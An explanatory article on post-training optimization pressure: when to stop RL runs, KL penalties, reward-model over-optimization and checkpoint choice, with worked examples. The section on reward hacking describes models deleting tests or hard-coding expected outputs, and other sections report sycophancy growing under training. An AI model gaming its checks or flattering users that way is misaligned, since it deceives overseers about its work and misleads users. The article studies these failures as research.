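# Who decides when a model has been optimized enough in alignment training

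## The training choices that set how hard a model is optimized

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. Much of post-training works by adjusting the model to raise a score that stands in for what people want. Developers decide how far to take this by choosing when to end the training, how close to keep the model to the version it started from, and which saved version to release to the public.

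### From base model to release

Later recipes grew out of one that OpenAI published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to follow an instruction, and hired 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives an answer a single score predicting how well a contractor would like it. The final step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them in place of humans, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred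 the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

When a task has a checkable answer, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic checker. Calvin University's teaching material *Training Pipeline* gives the usual cases: comparing the model's answer to a math problem with the computed result, running a program's test suite, or confirming that the model called the right software tool with the right inputs. The reward is then often just 1 or 0, which *Select and Improve* (2026) treats as standard.

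Recipes have since grown longer. Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes Tülu 3, an open model trained on about a million fine-tuning examples and about a million pairs of better and worse answers, followed by a small reinforcement-learning run with automatic checkers. By 2026, several developers were using reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then training one final model to reproduce all their skills. Moonshot AI used nine specialists for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek used more than ten for its V4. Lambert notes that the developers of the leading commercial models have not released full details.

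During a training run, the software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint or variant that a company considers releasing is called a candidate, and it goes through evaluation. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI wrote after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model, describes how the company evaluated ChatGPT candidates at the time. The company ran automated tests of math, coding and chat, as well as safety tests, some of which could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company tried the model on a small number of real users and counted their thumbs up and thumbs down before deciding whether to release it.

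### One update, step by step

Suppose a user writes that they plan to put all their savings into their brother's restaurant, and asks whether this is a good idea. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Say the model writes four answers, and the reward model scores them as follows.

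| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to give an opinion | 2 | −1.34 |
| Two blunt sentences: too risky | 4 | −0.45 |
| Lists the risks, suggests a smaller sum | 6 | +0.45 |
| Long and warm, calls the plan brave | 8 | +1.34 |

The last column shows each answer's advantage, calculated with the formula that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives for its experiments at Meta. The formula subtracts the group's average score, here 5, from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 2.24. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens more probable in answers with a positive advantage and less probable in the others. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment.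 To limit each step, the Meta experiments gave no further credit for changing a token's probability once it had moved 20 percent from its earlier value. The cycle then repeats with the next prompts, for 1,000 steps in those experiments.

The calculation uses the four scores but not the reasons for them. If the fourth answer got its 8 by being warm, the model becomes slightly warmer, and the next comparison is among four new answers that are slightly warmer on average. If all four answers had received the same score, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would not have changed the model.

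### Why the score is not the goal

The score is a measurable proxy for something that nobody can write down as a formula. A reward model is a proxy for a proxy, because it predicts what certain raters would like, and what they like is only a guide to what would help a user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model had learned the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

Length is the clearest example of the gap. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before rating, participants were asked how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, but not about length. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature analyzed. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated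 with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. Phrases of caution, which the researchers used as a rough marker of safety, were associated with almost no increase (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100.

A text search of the participants' written comments found that 24 percent of participants asked for more detail and only 7 percent asked for brevity. A reward model trained on ratings like these can correctly learn that people often want more detail but also wrongly learn that more words make an answer better, and its single score does not separate the two.

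The simple account of flattery, in which raters love it and models learn it from them, fits poorly with the evidence from preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found that the answer people chose agreed with the user more than the answer they rejected, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, though voters on the public site Chatbot Arena also leaned toward answers that endorsed invalid moral claims.

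A small bias can still grow as training continues. The same team trained a small model against an AI judge, which graded answers by a written rubric. The rubric for "supportiveness", which another model had drafted from a request that did not mention flattery, rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers tried twenty such values, and for each they trained one model on a rubric that stressed the value and one on a rubric that stressed its opposite. They counted how often each model went along with a claim it should have challenged. The average difference within a pair was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. They had picked those twenty values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, and twenty random ones gave differences in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. It does isolate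 one way a flaw in the grading turns into a habit of the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback also greatly amplifies a slight skew toward long answers in the preference data.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a reliable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In model training the pressure is optimization pressure, meaning how far training or selection moves a model toward higher proxy scores. Researchers have measured over-optimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert separates it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly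 on new ones. An over-optimized model also scores well on new examples, but the measure no longer tracks true quality, so more test questions graded in the same way would not expose the problem.

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Automatic checkers can be exploited too. A model rewarded for passing tests can delete the tests or write a program that contains only the expected outputs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition is broader and covers any case where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true standard. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the true one. They proved that, across all possible policies (ways of assigning probabilities to answers), an imperfect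 proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A constant reward gives every answer the same score, so a model can't learn from it. This result is discouraging, but it covers every possible policy, while a training run reaches only some of them, and developers have a good deal of control over how many.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

To control the movement, developers need a measure of it. The usual one is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which compares the trained model's probabilities with those of the reference model, the saved version from which reinforcement learning started. Take each possible answer, find the factor by which training has changed its probability, and take the logarithm of that factor. Then average over all the answers, weighting each by how often the trained model now gives it. With P for the trained model and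 Q for the reference, the formula, as *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives it, is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer y.

Suppose the restaurant question had only two possible answers, one frank and one flattering, and the reference model gave the frank one 80 percent of the time. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If training moves the split to 50–50, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If further training makes the model flatter 80 percent of the time, the divergence rises to about 0.83. The shift from the reference model has then doubled, from 30 to 60 percentage points, while the divergence has nearly quadrupled.

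The number doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. A model that moved from 80 percent flattery to an even split would also register 0.22. Real models have far too many possible answers to add up, so developers estimate the figure by sampling answers from the model in training, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the difference. In *Lecture 10* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert says that practitioners watch this figure during a run because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

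### Three decisions, and what they trade

Three decisions largely determine how far a model is optimized. The stopping point sets how many updates the model receives. The regularization strength sets how strongly training pulls the model back toward the reference model, usually through a penalty for drift scaled by the KL coefficient, or β, though some recent recipes omit the penalty. The choice of checkpoint determines which saved version goes to users, and it need not be the last. A developer that trains nine specialist models before producing the final one may have to make the first two decisions nine times.

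Besides these three decisions, developers choose how to weight different reward signals. OpenAI's graders consider whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and the company writes that these signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists "grading during reinforcement learning" among the things the company improved to align the model better. The weights mostly determine which behavior training encourages, and the three decisions how strongly, but the two interact because a bad weight does more damage in a longer run.

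Stopping a run that has broken is a purely engineering decision, but most of these choices also require a judgment about which failures are worse. A run that ends early may leave a model that still invents facts or ignores instructions, and one that ends late may leave a model that gives padded, flattering answers. A strong pull toward the reference model preserves its faults along with its knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made the model worse at some standard language tests, an effect they called an "alignment tax", and they changed the method to reduce it. Correcting a bias can also cause new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, and both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

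Training curves do not show which failure is worse, so someone has to decide. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way of closing a program. Lambert attributes such refusals less to the algorithm than to the balance its developers wanted between safety and other abilities. He recounts in *Lecture 9* that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, had checkpoints that did best on chat benchmarks with an AI judge, but released one with higher scores in math, code and reasoning. That choice may well have been right, but it was also a decision about which users the model should serve best, and a company with different customers could reasonably have chosen differently.

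Ouyang and colleagues could at least say whose preferences had trained their reward model. The optimization decisions raise similar questions about who ended the run, who set β and who picked the checkpoint, what evidence they had at the time, and what record of each choice remains for others to check.

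## When to stop training

A longer training run puts more optimization pressure on the model. When the score is only a proxy for what developers want, they have to stop before over-optimization sets in. If the score measured exactly what they wanted, they could train until it stopped rising, and running too long would only waste money on computing. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI built an experiment to measure when over-optimization begins.

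### The gold reward experiment

Measuring over-optimization requires many judgments of quality, and paying people to make them is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the score from Ouyang and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and called it the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy alone and checked the results with the gold reward.

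The experiments used two optimization methods. One was reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This method leaves the model unchanged, and a larger n means more optimization pressure.

With both methods, the average gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The paper gives an example with a very small proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold reward. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes that scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold reward. However, results for single prompts are erratic, and only averages over many prompts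 follow a smooth curve. For this riddle, the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes that did well on both scores.

### Where the peak lies

The researchers plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the model it started from. They set the starting model's score to zero and found two formulas that fitted the results.

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

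Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes roughly how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers fitted both constants to their data, separately for each method. The KL coefficient is also written β, but it is a different quantity. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in the gold score.

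The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/2β

and the gold score there is α²/4β. (The caption of one chart in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

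d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is β times that distance.

In a reinforcement learning run with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = exp(1), or about 2.72.

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top. Stopping at a divergence of 4 would lower the score by about 4 percent from its peak, and stopping at 16 would lower it by about 10 percent. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.4, the peak would move out to a divergence of about 20, nearly three times as far. A developer who believed β was 0.4 when it was really 0.5 would train too long and lose 18 percent of the best possible score, while one who made the opposite mistake would lose 9 percent. In this example,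 at least, trusting the reward model too much loses about twice as much of the score as trusting it too little.

For best-of-n sampling, α = 1 and β = 0.25 would put the peak at d = 2, a divergence of 4. With n answers per prompt, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak would come at about 150 answers. Divergence increases at very different rates under the two methods, and Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare them.

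Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher. More comparison data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests, though from only two sizes, that the safe length of a run depends mostly on the quality of the reward model.

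The researchers tracked the divergence during their runs to relate distance to training time. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Adding the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping earlier did, though the researchers cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their settings.

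Developers can also move the peak by collecting fresh comparisons partway through and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k such rounds would put the peak k times as far out, assuming that α and β stayed the same and the distances simply added up. They did not test this, and they expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short.

### Why developers cannot see the peak

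A real developer has no gold reward. If one existed, the developer would train on it directly. The experiment treated a reward model trained on contractors' rankings as the gold reward, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

Developers can build a second proxy and watch that instead. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes how Anthropic researchers did this in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only the first model for reinforcement learning. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

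This check can detect a model that exploits quirks in one half of the data, but not a bias that both halves share. If raters tend to favor long answers, as Chen and colleagues found, both reward models will learn to favor them, and both scores will rise together as the answers get longer. Fresh human ratings have the same weakness and cost much more. So a developer can see that one proxy has diverged from another, but quality may have started to fall earlier, or may not have started to fall yet.

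### Stopping without knowing the true reward

A developer who can't measure the true reward may still have some idea of how wrong the proxy reward could be. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop training in that case in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They studied worlds far simpler than conversation, such as a grid on which an agent moves one square at a time.

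In such a world, any policy can be written as a list of numbers showing how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward is an arrow, and a policy earns more reward the farther its point lies in the arrow's direction. The error in the proxy is the angle θ between the proxy arrow and the true arrow.

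Training starts with the point inside the shape and moves it straight along the proxy arrow. As long as θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a face and slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest. Each new face bends the path farther from the proxy arrow, and at some bend the path may turn more than 90 degrees away from the true arrow. If it does, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, but more slowly.

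When the path makes an angle φ with the proxy arrow, the proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times its maximum. The true arrow could lie up to θ farther from the path, so the true reward can start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ drops below sin θ. The developer should therefore stop when the proxy's rate of gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If the proxy could be off by 30 degrees, that means stopping at half the maximum rate. If it could be off by only 10 degrees, training can continue until the rate falls to about 17 percent of the maximum.

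Karwowski and colleagues proved that this rule prevents any fall in the true reward. If the proxy's gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, the rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst-case result. They tested it on four kinds of small worlds with randomly drawn rewards, and varied the optimization pressure by changing the strength of regularization rather than the length of a run. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. With the rule, it never fell, but stopping early gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The rule guards against a fall in every true reward within the angle θ, and most of those rewards would have kept rising.

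The guarantee depends on θ. If the proxy is worse than the developer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule. If the gains do not shrink steadily, the only harm is that the rule stops at a less than ideal point. The rule also requires estimates of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For a language model, the situations are all the texts it might be continuing, so the estimates would be expensive and noisy. The paper suggests that experts who can judge the true reward could help estimate θ, but this brings back the cost that the gold reward was meant to avoid. For language models, the theory is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure. It gives developers a reason to worry when a model keeps drifting and the score barely improves, and to stop sooner the less they trust the score.

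### How runs end in practice

Leaving aside company-ordered pauses, training runs in published recipes ended because the steps or compute ran out, scores leveled off, results on another test got worse, or the model had begun to exploit the reward.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a reinforcement learning run that stopped because of limited compute. The team released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The team noted that "performance had not yet fully saturated" when it stopped.

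Whether the extra 1,550 steps were worthwhile depends on the test. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. On AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares chat answers, the score fell from 78.6 before reinforcement learning to 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 after 2,300, so a developer who cared only about that test would have skipped this stage. This drop may not mean much to users, however. Lambert notes that gains on chat tests with AI judges often don't fully carry over to real use, and the same could well be true of losses.

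Waiting for scores to level off makes most sense when an automatic checker supplies the reward, because a higher score then usually means more correct answers. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a large reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model on reasoning problems "until convergence". The rule works poorly with a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores kept rising after the gold score had peaked. Even with a checker, letting a model drift far from its starting point can hurt performance. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that on two sets of math problems, more drift did not necessarily raise the reward. Models that drifted farther usually had lower average scores, although in one comparison the model that drifted farthest did best.

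A decline on a separate test is a more direct warning, but it is easier to spot in hindsight. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looked back at nine runs of on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a small student model writes answers and learns from how a teacher model scores them. Evaluations every 20 steps showed that stopping early would have kept most of the benefit. Average accuracy fell from 30.39 percent at step 200 to 29.75 percent at step 260. The paper also tested a rule that ends a run once the student's divergence from the teacher has fallen far enough. According to the paper, neither the best step nor the best threshold has been validated for other pairs of models.

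A drop of less than a point may also be noise. The Olmo team ran its evaluations three times on each of 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 1.48 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, but only 0.25 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The five-point fall on AlpacaEval was therefore about four standard deviations, while a one-point fall would have been very weak evidence of a real decline. More frequent testing would help, but evaluation already took 10 to 20 percent of the compute while the team was developing its recipe. Once a developer uses a test to decide when to stop, that test is no longer held out, so an unbiased final score has to come from a different one.

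The choice of training data can delay overoptimization. When the Olmo team trained a model only on following precise instructions, it got better at that but worse at chat. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this trade-off. It also lowered training rewards in each area without lowering test scores, which the team took as a sign that the model was exploiting the rewards less.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the clearest published case of developers limiting training because of reward hacking. The first of its two models, R1-Zero, learned only from fixed rules that checked its answers and their format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during a run of 10,400 steps. For R1, DeepSeek added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The paper explains that more steps with these rewards "may lead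 to reward hacking", and a chart shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek trusted learned rewards much less than fixed rules over a long run, but the two step counts don't measure how much more reliable the rules are, because much else differed between the runs.

DeepSeek could see the damage because programming problems have right answers. Some failures are obvious without any test, such as a model that repeats rare words because they happen to raise its score. A model that becomes slightly more flattering every hundred steps shows no such obvious sign.

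Developers face the same question in the stages before reinforcement learning. The Olmo team found early stopping important in preference tuning, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It made one pass over the data, so it varied the length of the run by changing the number of pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, the best-scoring stopping point can be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from versions of a 30-billion-parameter model that had made 1, 8 and 16 passes over the fine-tuning data. Training from the one-pass version collapsed because the model used tools often but had not learned to use them well. The 16-pass version scored higher than the 8-pass version, but reinforcement learning from it also failed. The researchers linked this failure to a roughly fivefold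 larger mismatch between the model's probabilities during training and its probabilities when generating text.

### How long runs last

The published figures come mainly from developers of open models.

| Run | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 | about 198 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, final stage | 1,700 | part of about 80 hours for all of R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 750 | about 9 days |
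| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 2,300 in total | about 27 days |

The DeepSeek runs used 512 processors. The Olmo times are estimates based on the roughly 1,000 seconds per step that the team reported for a representative run.

Steps are a poor unit for comparing training runs. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained models for 140 steps and R1-Zero trained for 10,400, but the 140-step run was longer when measured by passes through the data or answers per problem. Each of its steps covered 1,024 prompts from a set of about 7,500, so it went through the whole set about 20 times, and the model wrote about 150 answers to each problem. R1-Zero went through its data 1.6 times, with about 26 answers per problem. A stopping point given in steps means little without the number of prompts per step, the number of answers per prompt and the size of the dataset.

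Runs are also getting faster. The Olmo team first trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with about 15 days of reinforcement learning, then improved its software and repeated the run in 6 days with similar results. A developer with little money often runs out of compute before over-optimization becomes serious. Faster software and larger budgets make that less likely, so the developer needs some other reason to stop.

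### Leaving the decision to software

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the decision for cloud companies that train models for many customers on shared processors. The software runs in the scheduler, the program that assigns processors to jobs, and compares the score from each scheduled evaluation with the previous one. If the score falls twice in a row, the software ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job.

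The researchers tested this in a simulation with 200 jobs, most of them reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60 percent of those runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then declined, as in the results of Gao and colleagues. In the other 40 percent, it kept rising, with some noise. The scheduler had no access to the labels that distinguished the two groups.

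| Stopping rule | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped | Computing time spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Halfway through every run | 100% | 64.5% | 14.9% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| After two declines in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% |

Stopping every run halfway saved the most computing time, so a company that considered only its bill would choose that rule, even though this would stop training for customers whose models were still improving. The training loss, which the algorithm minimizes, was little help in deciding when to stop because it leveled off at about the same point in healthy and declining runs.

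The rule worked less well with noisier evaluations. In the noisiest condition, it caught 70 percent of the declining runs and stopped 14 percent of the healthy ones. The amount of computing time saved also depended on how often the model was evaluated. Evaluating after every 5 percent of a run saved 24 percent of the planned time, and evaluating after every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent.

These results come from invented training curves, and Zhang and colleagues call a test on records of real runs "the primary missing validation". The simulation also assumes that the evaluation measures true quality, which a real developer can't count on. If the evaluation has the same bias as the reward, the evaluation score will keep rising and the software will never intervene.

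People still make the main choices when they set up such a system. They decide which test to watch, how often to run it and how many declines to tolerate. Tolerating too many declines can effectively disable the safeguard. In the simulation, a rule that waited for two declines stopped 93 jobs, while one that waited for four stopped 2.

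## How strongly to hold the model near its starting point

A developer can discourage the model from drifting away from its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward, instead of ending the run early. The penalty equals the KL coefficient β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

### The objective and its solution

With the penalty included, the training algorithm tries to maximize

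J = E[r(y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and E is the average over the answers that π writes. For any one prompt, the best possible π is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

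Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook, proves this in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that expression in place of r(y) in the objective turns it into

J = β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* gives the maximum.

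Under the formula, if one answer's reward exceeds another's by β, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. If the gap is ten times β, training multiplies those odds by about 22,000. A small β therefore makes the model very sensitive to small differences in reward, including differences that are only errors.

The penalty for a sampled answer is usually a sum over its tokens. Suppose training has made every token of a 300-token answer 10 percent more probable than under the reference model. The logarithms of the probability ratios then add up to about 28.6, so with β = 0.05 the answer loses about 1.4 points of reward. In the restaurant example, that would cancel most of the warm answer's two-point lead over the one that listed the risks. However, a real run seldom reaches π*, so the final model depends on the length of the run as well as on β.

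### How a rare bad answer takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers. The reward is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent a spurious score, which is highest for the worst answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
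| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A developer who tested this reward on answers from the reference model would be pleased to find that it correlates with true acceptability at about 0.88. The correlation is this high because C is rare. The formula gives these results for four penalty strengths.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
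| Reference model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

With β = 0.1, the main effect is to replace B with A, which is what the developer wants. A's lead of 0.14 over B multiplies the odds of A over B by 4, while C's lead of 0.02 over A multiplies the odds of C over A by only 1.2. With β = 0.005, the same lead of 0.02 multiplies the odds of C over A by 55, so C becomes more common than A even though A started out 24.5 times as common. As β approaches zero, the model ends up giving C every time.

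The average reward rises in every row. Average acceptability peaks at a β of about 0.035, and below about 0.008 the trained model is worse than the reference model. Gao and colleagues' curves have the same shape, with distance in place of β. Someone who knew the true acceptabilities could choose 0.035, but a developer who saw only the rewards would choose the smallest β available.

### How developers choose β

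Many developers run a sweep, training with several values of β and keeping the one that does best on some evaluation. In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), the best value for a number puzzle was 0.001. A very high β stalled learning, and a very low one made the model collapse.

The choice of β, which sets how strongly the model is held near its starting point, depends on the evaluation. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chose their settings using a gold reward model's judgments. A developer who instead uses an AI judge that favors long answers will tend to pick the β that produces long answers. Whoever chooses the evaluation may therefore influence β more than the engineer who runs the sweep.

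Another approach is to choose the amount of drift and let software adjust β. Lambert describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, in the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models. At each step it calculates

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so it raises β by 2 percent. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 steps. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the target. Most developers now fix a small β or use none, and TRL, a widely used training library, dropped its controller in a rewrite.

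A team can also take its value of β from existing code or a published paper. Open-instruct, the training code behind the Tülu and Olmo models, uses a fixed β of 0.05. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports 0.1 for almost all its applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering. Starting from a default is fine, but a team that never tests it is using a value that somebody else chose for a different model and reward.

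Some developers lower β during the run. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries, with β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. In a comparison run with no penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon leveled off. When β was lowered in stages, accuracy kept improving well past that point.

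### Published values

Most developers of leading commercial models do not publish their coefficient, so the table draws on open models and research papers. The first two rows cover older models, Ouyang and colleagues' model and Meta's Llama 2, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues described in *Llama 2* (2023). The table also includes *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains models to operate apps through their screens, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares a new training algorithm with GRPO.

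| Source | β | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (history) | 0.02 | Following instructions, learned reward model |
| Llama 2 (history) | 0.01 for the two smaller models, 0.005 for the two larger | Chat, learned reward models |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Reasoning, fixed rules |
| Open-instruct, according to Lambert | 0.05 | General training code |
| Ono and colleagues | 0.01 | Summaries, learned reward model |
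| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | 0.1 or 0.01 | Search for new solutions to hard problems |
| *GUI-Libra* | 0.005 for 7-billion-parameter models | Operating apps |
| *ReToolSQL* | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | Database queries |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.04 | Small models trained from scratch |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.001 | Math word problems |

The largest β is a hundred times the smallest, but the team that used it did not necessarily hold its model a hundred times more tightly, because the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the penalty coefficient by the reward scale. A coefficient of 0.05 with rewards between 0 and 1 is equivalent to 0.5 with the same rewards scaled to between 0 and 10.

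GRPO complicates this further, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and GRPO applies the penalty separately, without that division. The standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the model solves half the time and 0.14 on one that it solves 2 percent of the time, so the same β makes the penalty about 3.6 times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

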